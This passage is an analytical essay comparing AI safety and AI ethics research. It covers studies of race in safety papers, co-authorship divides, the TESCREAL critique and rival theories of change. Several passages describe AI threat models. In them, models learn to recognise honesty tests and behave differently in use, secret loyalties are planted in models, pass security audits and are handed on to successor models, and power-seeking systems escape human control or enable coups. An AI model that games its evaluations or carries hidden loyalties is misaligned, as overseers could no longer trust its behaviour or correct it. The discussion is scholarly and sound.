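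The contrast between 11% and 78% is weaker still. The study defines ethics as research on harm to people and groups, so the 78% for ethics is unsurprising. The coding also did not count catastrophic risk or unspecified "harmful content" as harm to people. An abstract about stopping a model from helping someone start a pandemic would count only if it also named another harm. The 11% therefore measures how often safety researchers mention the kinds of harm that ethics researchers study.

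The objection does not apply to some of the findings. The definition of safety allows researchers to interview users or examine a system in a hospital, yet only about 1% of safety papers use evidence of either kind. The category for evaluating harm and trustworthiness explicitly includes biased and unfair outputs, so a paper on race could have gone there, but none of its 91 safety papers makes race a substantial topic.

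Silva and Oduro go further and conclude that whether a harm is treated as catastrophe or bias depends on who suffers it, not on how severe it is. They did not code severity, so their data can't show this. Almost nine in ten safety papers mention no social harm to anyone, so the count is better evidence that the field writes little about people than that it singles out Black people for neglect.

### Checking the labels, and a better test

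The labels look fairly reliable for what they measure. Silva and Oduro had a Google model, Gemma, repeat the work on samples, and they measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.89 for keeping or dropping a paper, 0.70 for social harm and 0.91 for naming Black communities, but only 0.46 for deciding whether ethics or safety was central to a paper. One of the two authors then judged 131 labels where the models differed, and sided with the study's label in 96 of them. This check can't catch papers that both models got wrong, and nobody outside the project took part in it.

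A larger problem is that the sample leaves out preprints, workshops and company reports, where many safety researchers publish. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers cover controlling AI systems, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. Silva and Oduro were surprised that a field so worried about catastrophe writes so little about it, but people probably publish that work elsewhere. The count also relies on abstracts, so it misses papers that discuss race only in the body. The authors promise to release their data once a venue accepts the study.

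The coding method in Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* would make a fairer test. It combined the risks that safety and ethics researchers study into a single list, and a coder could give each paper up to three entries from it. A paper on racial bias in a safety filter could then count under both bias and misuse. To test Silva and Oduro's claim, coders who didn't know a paper's class or conference would separately record the kind of system, the kind of harm and the people affected. "Safety research" would mean work by people whom safety organisations employ or fund, whatever its topic, so that the definition wouldn't determine in advance what share of the papers dealt with race.

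The omission still appears when papers are selected largely by source, as in Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's data. Their 1,780 safety papers come from the collection behind *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a systematic review of mostly peer-reviewed safety research, and from 35 safety laboratories and individual researchers. Their 1,775 ethics papers are the full proceedings of two conferences. Words to do with racial disparity, injustice and the lack of any way to appeal a decision appear almost exclusively in the ethics papers. Participatory methods, in which affected people help with the design, are nearly absent from the safety papers. So the gap is real, though these word frequencies don't measure how many safety papers deal with race, and the definitions in Silva and Oduro's study probably make the gap look wider than it is.

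### Who works with whom

The gap would matter less if safety researchers regularly worked with people who study discrimination. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller looked at who writes papers together. They used keyword lists and then a language model to select 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They classed papers that matched only safety keywords as pure safety, those that matched only ethics keywords as pure ethics, and the rest as mixed. They scored authors in the same way and drew a network of the 4,564 people with at least two papers.

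Roytburg and Miller's main result is that 83.1% of co-author links join people from the same community. They describe these people as focused exclusively on safety or on ethics, but their own figures put 51% of authors in the mixed group. By their definitions, an author with only pure safety papers can't have written one with an author who has only pure ethics papers, so every link between the communities must involve a mixed author. Roytburg and Miller therefore seem to have assigned mixed authors to one community or the other.

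The method also pushes the figure up. Two people who write a paper together both get a score from it, so they tend to end up on the same side whatever else they work on. Roytburg and Miller compared their result with networks whose labels they had shuffled at random. But the shuffling also breaks the connection between co-authors' scores, so the comparison can't correct for this effect.

The two fields look less divided by their measure of distance. They counted the pairs of authors who could be connected through a chain of at most five co-authorships. Such chains connected 16.9% of pairs made up of a safety author and an ethics author, compared with 21.5% in a network with random labels. They connected 23.6% of pairs of safety authors but only 15.0% of pairs of ethics authors, so an ethics researcher was slightly easier to connect to a safety researcher than to another ethics researcher.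 This looks more like a fairly compact safety network beside a scattered ethics one than like two isolated camps.

Roytburg and Miller also warn that contact between the two fields depends on a few well-connected people. The top 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between them. With random labels the figure is 52.9%, so most of this concentration would exist without any divide. Roytburg and Miller have since released their code and data, so others could rerun the analysis with the mixed authors as a separate group.

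Researchers can also take up each other's ideas without writing together. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a language model score how much each paper engages with the other field and how much it combines the concerns of both. They classed 95.4% of papers as "disengagement", which they define as a deliberate refusal to engage with the tensions between the fields. But the scores can't show that a refusal was deliberate, because someone who writes about how a neural network stores the names of cities has little reason to bring up discrimination law.

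The neglect is mutual, since about 60% of safety papers never refer to AI ethics and 75% of ethics papers never refer to AI safety. Few papers in either field reject the other's way of framing the problem, but ethics papers were over four times as likely to do so (1.48% against 0.34%). These figures are somewhat uncertain because the model and the two researchers at first agreed only moderately, with kappas of 0.48 and 0.38. Agreement became substantial after the researchers read the model's reasons and revised some of their own scores. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found that papers which do engage closely with the other field often concern value alignment, the question of whose values a model should follow.

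### A community with its own institutions

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues offer an explanation of how a field can keep its priorities for so long. They describe AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. It formed from overlapping circles interested in existential risk, effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good) and longtermism (the view that the far future matters a great deal morally). They studied four activities that hold this community together: web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions.

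They illustrate the process with an imaginary student who worries about the ethics of computing. She joins a campus group, reads Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows the forums and takes a job building language models to make them safer. She never has to meet anyone who works on housing discrimination. Money also helped the community grow. In 2022 the Future Fund, which the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried financed, gave grants to many of the community's organisations and projects. The fund dissolved when his exchange went bankrupt, but by then members of the community worked across technology companies, universities and policy organisations.

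This is a believable structural explanation of how an omission could last without anyone intending it. It doesn't show that the community's priorities are wrong, and Ahmed and colleagues deliberately leave other communities aside. AI ethics has its own conferences, funders and favourite books, while AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference to itself, according to Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh. In Silva and Oduro's count, 97.1% of safety papers and about two thirds of ethics papers appeared at the general machine-learning and language conferences. The separate institutions that Ahmed and colleagues describe mostly recruit, fund and persuade people. Transformer suggests that staying outside universities freed these researchers from academia's drawbacks but may have deprived them of some of its strengths.

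### The argument from eugenics

Ahmed and colleagues published their work in a journal issue whose theme, according to Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, is that shaping how people talk about the AI industry is itself a form of power. In the same issue, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres offer a much harsher explanation. They argue that the drive to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most kinds of intellectual work, descends from eugenics. They coined "TESCREAL", their acronym for the movements behind this drive, while Torres was curating a series on modern eugenics for the magazine Truthdig, according to the magazine's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*

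Gebru and Torres begin by tracing transhumanism, the ideal of using technology to improve human beings, to the Anglo-American eugenics of the twentieth century. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, was also president of the British Eugenics Society. The other movements in the bundle share people and ideas with transhumanism, including a high regard for measured intelligence.

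Gebru and Torres argue that the eugenicists' racism, xenophobia, classism, ableism and sexism are still widespread among people who want to build AGI. In their view, these people therefore build systems that harm marginalised groups and centralise power, and use the language of safety to avoid accountability. They propose instead to build systems for defined tasks, for which engineers can write safety protocols. Silva and Oduro accept Gebru and Torres's history and use it to argue that the neglect of anti-Black racism in AI safety is no accident.

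One reply is that a claim's origins don't refute it. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also pioneered correlation and regression, and researchers use both methods to measure racial bias in hiring models. Whether an AI system could escape its developers' control depends on the system, not on the views of whoever first worried about it.

Gebru and Torres can answer this objection because their argument isn't only about origins. If eugenic attitudes persist, they could affect what researchers study now, and the history is a good reason to look for them. But showing that they persist requires evidence about the present. The low count of safety papers on race is consistent with their view, but equally consistent with more ordinary explanations. Researchers may divide the labour, or conferences may reward benchmarks. Some prominent figures say openly that they consider extinction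 a graver matter than discrimination, a moral position that doesn't require ranking races. Ethics papers at the machine-learning conferences also seldom focus on race, which counts in favour of the more ordinary explanations.

Another reply is that the grouping is too loose, because it puts people who are racing to build AGI together with people who want to stop them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known writers of the rationalist movement (the R in the acronym), believes that any superintelligence built with current methods would cause human extinction. Silva and Oduro, following Gebru and Torres, treat the hope of utopia and the fear of apocalypse as parts of one outlook, in which the threat drives people to develop AGI first. That describes some founders of AI companies reasonably well, but not a campaigner who wants the companies shut down. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh likewise warn against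 the simplified stories that all safety practitioners are committed longtermists and that all ethics researchers deny AI's capabilities.

A loose label can still be useful in a history of ideas, as "romanticism" is, provided nobody uses it to infer what a particular engineer believes. Most safety research papers are about interpreting, attacking or training models, and readers can learn little about the writers' politics from the titles or abstracts. A survey comparing safety researchers' attitudes on race and disability with those of other computer scientists would be more direct evidence about Gebru and Torres's claim than the movement's intellectual origins are.

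Their practical recommendation does not depend on the history. Jaiswal's summary of the paper, *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025), stresses their objection to systems with "undefined" applications. An engineer who had never heard of eugenics could make the same objection, and many safety researchers would agree with her that nobody can test a product properly without knowing what people will use it for.

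### Changing the work or changing the word

If AI safety research does leave out harms that matter, researchers could change their work or redefine the term "AI safety". The philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson argued for changing the work in a 2023 *Science* editorial, *AI safety on whose terms?* In their view, technical improvements alone can't make a model safe, because harm also depends on the people and institutions around it. They called for a "sociotechnical" approach that studies models together with those people and institutions. They also objected to technologists deciding alone which risks count.

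Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2025) make a similar recommendation in *AI going rogue?*, based on a review of the literature on existential risk. They want researchers to focus less on the worst imaginable outcome and more on the structural and sociotechnical conditions under which people use AI, since any future with AI must develop from those conditions.

In *What Is AI Safety?*, Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini defend the Safety Conception, on which a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms caused by AI systems. They argue that the field would be better off with this than with the narrower Catastrophic Conception. Researchers would then have to judge work on bias, privacy or runaway systems on its merits and could not dismiss any of it as belonging to another field. They also observe that safety research mostly asks how to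 prevent a given outcome, and that work challenging its assumptions is often "outside of the remit".

Applying the Safety Conception to Silva and Oduro's data changes the results substantially. The ethics and safety classes merge into 6,408 safety papers, of which 55% mention harm to people and 4% focus on race. The research itself, including whom the researchers talked to, stays the same. The new definition is therefore useful only if work labeled "safety" attracts money and authority, which to some extent it does. Governments have set up AI safety institutes, and companies write safety frameworks. If bias counts as a safety problem, an institute will find it harder to justify having nobody working on it.

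A broader name could also hide harms. *AI Safety* (2024) points out that "AI safety" does not seem to require transparency, so a system that causes structural harm could count as safe as long as nobody can see the harm. Silva and Oduro have a related worry, and don't want readers to take their findings as a case for moving research on race into safety "on safety's existing terms". If that happened, a study of how dialect speakers experience a content filter might be reduced to a benchmark score.

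Lazar and Nelson ask for more, and the change they want is easier to check. If safety researchers took up a sociotechnical approach, the share of their papers that use participants, deployed systems or audits should rise from about 1%. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found a faint sign of movement. They report that 2.71% of safety papers, against 1.36% of ethics papers, put the two fields' concerns side by side without engaging closely with the other field. They think this difference may reflect calls like Lazar and Nelson's.

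Lazar and Nelson's proposal comes closer to what an anti-oppressive theory of change needs, because it raises the question of who decides. But a safety team could hire a sociologist, spend a year in a hospital and still choose on its own which risks deserve attention. In the Dutch benefits scandal, the Safety Conception would have made the families' complaint a matter of AI safety, and a sociotechnical team might have found the fault sooner by visiting them. Either way, the authorities would still have decided whether to switch the system off.

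## Other theories of change in AI safety

Few people in AI safety start by asking who should decide whether a system gets switched on. Four other strategies are more common: solving alignment as a technical problem, gaining influence inside companies and governments, slowing or stopping development, and preventing a small group from seizing power with AI. Many people support more than one, but each strategy is based on a different view of where the danger lies and has a different weakest assumption.

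### Solving alignment and getting developers to use the solution

Many researchers fear that highly capable AI agents would seek power, because power helps with almost any goal, and so permanently disempower humanity. If so, the obvious remedy is a method for building systems that reliably pursue the goals their developers intend. In this theory of change, researchers find such a method, developers apply it to their most capable models, and those models stay under human control even when they are capable of escaping it.

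Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed plan of this kind. Developers first train a model to behave well, using other AI systems to help people judge answers that are too complex to check alone. In case that fails, they also treat the model as a possible intruder, restricting what it can reach and monitoring what it does. One of the plan's stated assumptions is that AI won't leap far ahead without a matching jump in computing or research effort, which would give researchers time to try their methods on weaker models first.

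Developers do sometimes adopt alignment methods eagerly. Training on human ratings came partly out of safety research, and companies adopted it because it also made chatbots more useful. They would have less reason to adopt a method that doubled the cost of a model and that no customer would notice. The assumption that anyone can tell whether a method has worked is even weaker. A company that tests a model for honesty may struggle to distinguish an honest model from one that has learnt to recognise tests. If every developer adopted a method that produced the second kind, they would all overestimate their safety.

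Shah and colleagues divide the risks of AI into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, and concentrate on misuse and misalignment. They define structural risks as harms that arise from the interaction of many people, organisations and AI systems, and that correcting any one of these would not have prevented. This is close to what Young meant by structure. A technical plan can reasonably leave such risks out, but it could then succeed completely without reducing them. An aligned system does what somebody wants, and companies and states do not reliably put their wisest or kindest people in charge. Software that did exactly what the Dutch authorities wanted could still have ruined the families it flagged.

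### Gaining influence inside companies and governments

People who follow this strategy think a few decisions by a few companies and governments will largely determine how dangerous AI becomes, and they try to be present when those decisions come up. They take jobs at the companies, advise ministers, fund policy research and help one another get useful posts. Once their colleagues trust them, they argue for more testing, a later release or a better law, and they sometimes succeed.

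Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, described a modest version in *Ten people on the inside* (2025). He imagined a company in a hurry where about ten employees take misalignment seriously but the leaders don't. The ten couldn't stop a release, but they might still put in place precautions that need few resources, especially if outside researchers had already worked out which ones to use.

In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024), Richard Ngo observed that AI safety advocates had been involved in founding three of the leading AI companies, presumably including OpenAI, where he then worked. It is less clear whether this reduced the danger, because a company that tries to build AI safely still builds AI, and its rivals respond. In a talk published in March 2025, Ngo included a massive acceleration of AI among the harms that the safety movement might cause.

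The strategy assumes that insiders will still object when they have the most to lose. Suppose an engineer joins a company to argue for longer testing. For two years she improves its models, which is her job and also earns her colleagues' trust. Then a rival announces a launch, and her managers want to cut the testing short. By now she has shares in the company, most of her friends work there, and if she makes too much trouble she may lose the position she joined to get. She may also sincerely believe by then that the world is better off if her company beats its rivals.

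Agnew and colleagues ask whose consent a remedy needs. The strategy of working inside companies and governments depends heavily on the consent of those in charge, since an employer can ignore or dismiss an adviser, and a new government can replace the officials appointed by the last one. The strategy also gives no direct power to people outside those institutions. A worried employee may speak up for job applicants whom a model rejects, but the applicants can't choose, instruct or replace her.

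### Slowing or stopping development

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares don't expect alignment research to succeed in time. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they call for an international agreement to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. In its October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, the Future of Life Institute also calls for a prohibition, to be lifted only with strong public support and broad scientific agreement that the work can be done safely.

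The chain begins when campaigners persuade the public that the danger is real, as protests and populist campaigns tried to do in 2026. Voters then press their governments. The governments whose companies lead the field agree on a limit, and inspectors enforce it. Researchers use the extra time to make AI safe, or societies use it to decide they don't want superintelligence at all.

Enforcement has some chance of working because the largest training runs need enormous numbers of specialised chips that only a few companies can make, and the data centres that house them are difficult to hide. But the strategy assumes that rival states would prefer a shared limit to a lead for as long as the limit had to last. They would suspect each other of running secret projects. As algorithms improved, a dangerous model would also need fewer chips, so inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller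 facilities.

The condition about public support would give ordinary people a say, which alignment research and insider influence do not. But a majority can support a technology that harms a minority. A treaty on superintelligence would also leave today's systems running, because software that assigns risk scores to benefit claims or sets a courier's shifts needs only a tiny fraction of the computing power that such a treaty would limit.

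### Preventing a small group from seizing power

A general who wants to overthrow a government needs soldiers and officials to cooperate, and any of them can refuse. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this need, even in established democracies, and describe three ways this could happen.

In one scenario, leaders replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only them. A president whose drones will fire on a crowd no longer depends on soldiers being willing to do it.

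In another scenario, someone at an AI company builds a secret loyalty into a model. The model passes its security tests, the army buys it, and it follows the army's orders until they conflict with what the person who planted the loyalty wants. If AI systems did most of the design work on their successors, the loyalty could pass from one generation of models to the next, and few people would be in a position to notice.

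The remaining route is exclusive access, in which a handful of executives or officials keep the strongest systems for themselves. This gives them the equivalent of a huge staff of expert strategists, hackers and weapons designers that nobody else can match. They use it to accumulate power until they can take full control.

Davidson and colleagues want developers to ban the use of AI for coups, enforce the ban even against their own executives, and audit models for secret loyalties. They also want companies to share powerful systems with several institutions, and governments to buy AI for critical functions from several independent suppliers. If the strategy works, no AI system will carry out a coup, and anyone plotting one will face others with equally good systems.

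All this assumes that people at the top will accept limits on themselves. They are probably most likely to do so early on, while no executive or politician can be sure of being the one who would benefit from having no limits. Once one group has pulled ahead, its members have much more to lose by agreeing, and the people who want to restrain them have less to bargain with.

Alignment research complicates this strategy. People who attempted a coup with AI would have to give their systems a great deal of power and could not easily use other people to check them, which would make it easier for a misaligned system to take over. Better alignment would reduce that danger. But a dictator would most want a perfectly obedient system, so solving alignment without safeguards against coups could make a coup easier.

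### Losing influence without a coup

Humanity could also lose power without anyone seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that people influence the economy, culture and the state both explicitly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because these systems need human work and judgement to function. A government that depends on taxes from wages and on clerks and soldiers has a reason to keep its people healthy and reasonably content even between elections.

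If AI takes over the work, that reason weakens. The explicit controls weaken too, since a consumer without a wage has little to spend. If an institution already has incentives to do things that are bad for people, AI may help it act on them more efficiently. The systems also affect one another. Companies that no longer need employees can spend their profits on changing the law, and the new laws can bring them more profit. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end with people unable to command resources or influence what happens, and perhaps even unable to get what they need to survive. Each step might look like an ordinary improvement in efficiency.

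The proposed solution is less developed than the account of the problem. Roughly, researchers would measure how much influence people still have, governments would limit how much of it AI displaces, and citizens would get stronger means of control. This relies on the weak assumption that people would notice their loss of influence while they still had enough to reverse it.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes another assumption that such scenarios share, that AI keeps improving without interruption while people gradually lose influence. These two trends could conflict. If AI damaged the economy badly enough, companies might run out of customers who could pay for the next generation of models, and progress would stall. However, disempowerment doesn't require a visible collapse. An economy in which AI companies mostly traded with one another could grow quickly while most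 people's share of it shrank.

Like an anti-oppressive theory of change, both accounts treat power as the problem. Davidson and colleagues worry that a few people could rule even if the AI works perfectly. Kulveit and colleagues describe a harm that institutions can produce without anyone intending it, much as Young described oppression.

These theories differ from the anti-oppressive view in what they want to protect. Preventing a coup means defending the present distribution of power against a much worse one. A country could adopt every safeguard that Davidson and colleagues recommend and still run the Dutch risk assessments, because setting those up didn't require a coup. The institutions that would share access to powerful AI are also more likely to be a parliament, a court and a rival company than a couriers' union. Kulveit and colleagues start from the premise that today's systems serve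 human interests fairly well, and in a footnote they set aside whether those systems are just. Their argument only requires that things could get worse, so someone who shares their fear may have no particular objection to present hierarchies.

The two views could still learn from each other. The people Young called marginalised have already lost the influence that comes from being needed at work, so how institutions treat them is some evidence of what everyone else might expect. That evidence is mixed. Pensioners in many rich countries do fairly well without working, probably in part because they vote in large numbers, while asylum seekers who are not allowed to work or vote often do much worse. So political rights can protect people whose labour nobody needs, at least while others still pay taxes on their wages.

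### Five things to do on a ship

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, has a scheme into which all these strategies fit. In *Rowing, Steering, Anchoring, Equity, Mutiny*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes, he compares the world to a ship and describes five ways of trying to improve life on board:

- *Rowing* gets the ship to its present destination faster, by advancing science, technology and economic growth.
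- *Steering* means looking ahead for a better destination, or for a disaster to avoid.
- *Anchoring* holds the ship in place, or tries to return the world to how it was a generation or two ago.
- *Equity* means fairer relations between the people on board, through redistribution or advocacy for the underprivileged.
- *Mutiny* challenges the ship's whole premise and power structure.

Karnofsky says the analogy leaves open which of the five is best, since that depends on where the ship is going, who decides and what those people are like. His preferences rest largely on the historical record. He thinks rowing has made life better for the vast majority of people over the last couple of hundred years, although he can't say exactly why, and he accepts that suspicion is reasonable when investors say that getting rich also helps the world. He is more cautious about a sudden acceleration of progress.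 He considers the record of equity very good, citing civil rights movements, social safety nets and foreign aid. He finds the record of steering unimpressive. He considers communism an embarrassing attempt at it, and he knows of hardly any case in which people foresaw a specific development more than 10 or 20 years away and successfully intervened. He still favours steering because he thinks advanced AI and climate change are easier to foresee than past turning points were.

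Karnofsky classes efforts to navigate the arrival of advanced AI as steering, and alignment research fits easily in that category. Gaining influence inside AI companies is also steering, but the people who do it have to row as well, since their work usually speeds up the company. The campaign to slow or stop development combines steering with anchoring. Karnofsky is generally unenthusiastic about anchoring, but he approves of keeping changes gradual so that people can correct course.

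Preventing AI-enabled coups is a form of steering, because it aims to avoid one specific disaster, and partly a form of anchoring, because it tries to keep existing checks on power in place. Like supporters of mutiny, its supporters care about who holds power, but the takeover they have in mind is one by people who are already powerful. Resisting gradual disempowerment fits much the same categories. An anti-oppressive theory of change combines equity with mutiny. Its defenders also make a claim about steering when they say that shifting power would prevent a catastrophe.

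How much of the anti-oppressive view is mutiny, in Karnofsky's terms, depends on what people mean by changing the system. Karnofsky finds that some mean a revolution, such as abolishing private property, some mean much greater redistribution, which he would call equity, and some only adopt a certain tone without proposing any distinctive policy. He is sceptical of revolution because he has heard few specific proposals for it, apart from socialist and Marxist ones that he rejects, and because he thinks sudden upheavals have usually turned out worse than gradual reform. The anti-oppressive view is ambiguous in the same way. Karnofsky could probably support a reform that gave a panel of job applicants a veto over a hiring model. "Dismantling the structures that subordinate people" could mean creating many such panels or taking AI companies away from their owners.

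Karnofsky's reading of history supports the anti-oppressive view more than it supports steering, the strategy he favours. He thinks equity has a very good record and steering a poor one, so someone could reasonably put her money into equity and hope that it helped with AI as well. Karnofsky allows that a more equal world might be better at preparing for major events, but he thinks that work aimed at equity tends to look different from work aimed at steering. His evidence that equity works also comes from problems such as poverty and legal discrimination, where the people affected could see the harm and say when it had stopped, rather than from dangers that had not yet appeared.

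### Ngo's criticism of power-seeking

Ngo's 2024 essay criticises AI safety for gathering power, which at first makes it sound like an anti-oppressive critique. He calls the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking", meaning that its members tend to do things that increase its power, whatever their motives. They raise a lot of money, pursue influence in governments and companies, and try to shape the values of AI systems. They also favour people who share their worries for jobs and grants, try to prevent the release of some research and models, and recruit students. Ngo accepts that getting anything done requires some of this, but he thinks AI safety does more of it than most advocacy groups because its members focus on results, feel that time is short and concentrate on elites.

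The drawback, according to Ngo, is that the world has strong defences against anyone who gathers power. Outsiders can't easily check a group's motives, so they judge it by its effect on the balance of power. He counts AI ethics researchers' question of whose values AI will follow as one of these defences, along with criticism of billionaire philanthropy and the growth of an "accelerationist" movement that supports open-source AI. He expects power struggles over AI to get harder as more people realise what control over it is worth, because some of those people will be extremely good at winning such struggles.

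He therefore recommends work that people can see is legitimate, such as informing the public or designing ways to keep power from becoming too concentrated. He also thinks decision-makers' competence matters more than whether they already worry about AI, since its growing capabilities will worry them soon enough. In a later addition he warned that people who believe it is their own job to "ensure" that things go well will try to control others, provoke them, and then look for still more control.

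Several commenters pointed out that OpenAI, Ngo's employer, was trying to acquire far more power than any advocacy group, and that much of what Ngo called power-seeking was an attempt to restrain companies like it. Ngo replied that the public already knows companies seek power and distrusts them for it. That is fair, but a movement that wants to restrain a powerful company also needs power to do so.

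Others doubted the comparison with other movements. One asked whether AI safety seeks more power than the Sierra Club, an American environmental organisation, or the Fabian Society, a British socialist one. Ngo replied that he had said "most" advocacy groups and had never claimed to be sure. Nobody in the exchange offered a measurement. Another commenter denied that AI safety is a single community, since some of its organisations oppose one another and a major funder refuses to support one of them. Ngo compared this to an Episcopalian telling an atheist that he has nothing to do with the Baptists.

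People also disagreed about what counts as seeking power. If a woman goes to a party hoping to meet someone who can get her a job in housing policy, it sounds absurd to call that a grab for power. Ngo, who was describing a pattern across a whole movement, agreed about the single party but said it would be different if someone took every chance to pitch herself to the most powerful people she could find.

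Will Aldred drew the opposite lesson from Ngo's essay and suggested that the movement could get better at winning power struggles, even though this would be uncooperative. Another critic thought legitimacy and general competence would not be enough, and that people with a rare combination of qualities would have to hold power, under constraints. Ngo replied that such conclusions came from misjudging how likely disaster is. This disagreement may be impossible to settle by discussing strategy, because someone who expects catastrophe within a few years has much less reason to wait for the public to agree.

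The most damaging reply came later, in a review posted under *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*. The reviewer gave the essay a score of zero without disputing Ngo's facts. The reviewer argued that any issue that becomes politically prominent in the United States will also become polarised unless the electoral system changes, so AI safety advocates can't avoid polarisation while winning the public attention they need to get laws passed. If the reviewer is right, the strategy of slowing AI through public pressure would struggle from the first step, as would any other strategy that needs broad support.

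Ngo's criticism also applies to the anti-oppressive view. Vetoes and committee seats are forms of power, so people who ask for them can expect the same defensive reaction from companies, and perhaps from groups that did not get a seat. Activists can answer that the power would go to the people AI harms, not to themselves, but this is convincing only if those people can choose their own representatives.

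In the talk published in 2025, Ngo said that AI safety had entered a third phase. Its members first developed ideas, then founded organisations, and now affect national politics, where mistakes can do enormous harm. He gave environmentalism as an example of a movement that had failed at this scale, blaming it for obstructing nuclear power, though he asked the audience to take his provocations at about 80% strength. He called for more "sociopolitical thinking", meaning the study of the deep forces that shape politics over decades.

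Ngo argued that technology increases the rewards of exceptional talent while bureaucracy keeps growing. He thought people who mainly fear the first trend see AI risk as a problem of anarchy, in which a few terrorists might obtain biological weapons, so they want central control. Those who mainly fear the second want to decentralise AI because, in his view, they see the risk as a concentration of power. He hoped for checks and balances, like those in the US Constitution, that both camps could trust.

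Some of Ngo's evidence was weak. He attributed faster economic growth in the United States than in Europe mostly to lighter regulation. A commenter calculated that from 2000 to 2022 the American economy grew by 55% and the European economy by 35%, while their populations grew by about 20% and 5%. With European population growth, the American economy would have grown by about 36% (1.55 ÷ 1.20 × 1.05 ≈ 1.36). Other commenters then argued over whether productivity had diverged, which depends on how economists adjust for prices.

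Ngo also associated the fear of concentrated power with Republicans and the West Coast technology elite. Another commenter objected that the American left has campaigned for years against the unaccountable power of big technology companies, through antitrust policy and criticism of surveillance. The commenter conceded that most of these critics are hostile to AI safety, but argued that they could become its allies against the companies. Ngo agreed about corporate power but doubted that political insiders could effectively oppose the growth of the state. Such an alliance is easiest to imagine around preventing coups, because someone who wants to break up a technology company and someone who fears that its chief executive will take over the country could support many of the same laws.

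They would still disagree about when the work was finished. The table lists the anti-oppressive strategy and its four rivals, with a sign for each that would show it was failing.

| Strategy | Cause of danger | Who acts | Lever | Time needed | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solve alignment | AI systems with goals that nobody intended | Researchers and developers | Training methods, oversight, monitoring | Unknown, but before systems become too capable to correct | Models behave well in tests and differently in use |
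| Gain influence inside | Careless decisions at a few companies and governments | Employees, advisers and officials | Trust and position | Years of preparation before a decisive moment | Insiders leave, or approve what they joined to prevent |
| Slow or stop development | AI that advances faster than anyone can make it safe | Campaigners, voters and states | Public pressure, treaties, control of chips | Years to negotiate, perhaps decades to enforce | A major state refuses to join, or cheats |
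| Prevent a seizure of power | AI that removes the need for other people's cooperation | Developers, legislatures and auditors | Rules for AI systems, audits, shared access | Before AI replaces most soldiers and officials | A leader controls powerful AI that nobody else can inspect |
| Shift power to harmed groups | Unequal power over how people build and use AI | Affected groups and their allies | Vetoes, representation, organising, refusal | Months for one product, generations for a social structure | Affected groups get seats, but the same people still decide |

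## Should preventing extinction come before ending present injustice?

A foundation with one budget, or a graduate with one career, can't pursue every strategy for making AI safer. Many people who worry about extinction think preventing it should come first. Extinction would kill everybody, including everybody who is now oppressed. It would also be irreversible, whereas a society that ends an injustice can at least compensate the survivors. With so many lives at stake, even a tiny reduction in the probability of extinction might do more good than a large and certain success against discrimination.

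### What Tegmark and Hinton said

Silva and Oduro illustrate this priority argument with two statements from 2023. One is by Max Tegmark, the MIT professor who heads the Future of Life Institute. The other is by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who left Google that year to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Silva and Oduro omit important words from both statements.

Tegmark made his remark in a broadcast discussion, Democracy Now!'s *Artificial Intelligence “Godfathers” Call for Regulation*. Another guest was Tawana Petty of the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against discriminatory AI. She said that women had warned for years about false arrests and police surveillance, and that the mostly white men of the tech industry had ignored these warnings before they began to talk about future risks. Tegmark replied that extinction could be only years away, and that "once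 we're all extinct, you know, all these other issues cease to even matter". But in the same answer he strongly supported what Petty had said and rejected choosing between the two kinds of risk, which he compared to giving up cancer prevention because it distracts from stroke prevention.

Hinton told CNN that the concerns of Timnit Gebru, who lost her job at Google after a dispute over a paper on language models, were not as "existentially serious" as AI taking over. When Rolling Stone asked whether he stood by this, he called the possibility of a much smarter digital intelligence replacing us "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination". Silva and Oduro end their quotation there, but Hinton went on to say that bias and discrimination were happening now and "need to be confronted urgently".

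Both men ranked extinction as the graver danger, but neither said that injustice could wait. Their critics had reason to want more than a sentence of support. TRT World's *Scientists warn of AI dangers but disagree on solutions* reports that Margaret Mitchell, a former leader of Google's AI ethics team, was upset that Hinton had not spoken out at Google, especially after Gebru's departure. She called it a privilege to skip over present discrimination and worry about something farther off. Hinton told Rolling Stone that he had stayed out of it because colleagues he trusted disagreed about the case. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who was on the programme with Petty and Tegmark, cited his work on a declaration on responsible AI in 2016. He thought new regulation would reduce all the risks.

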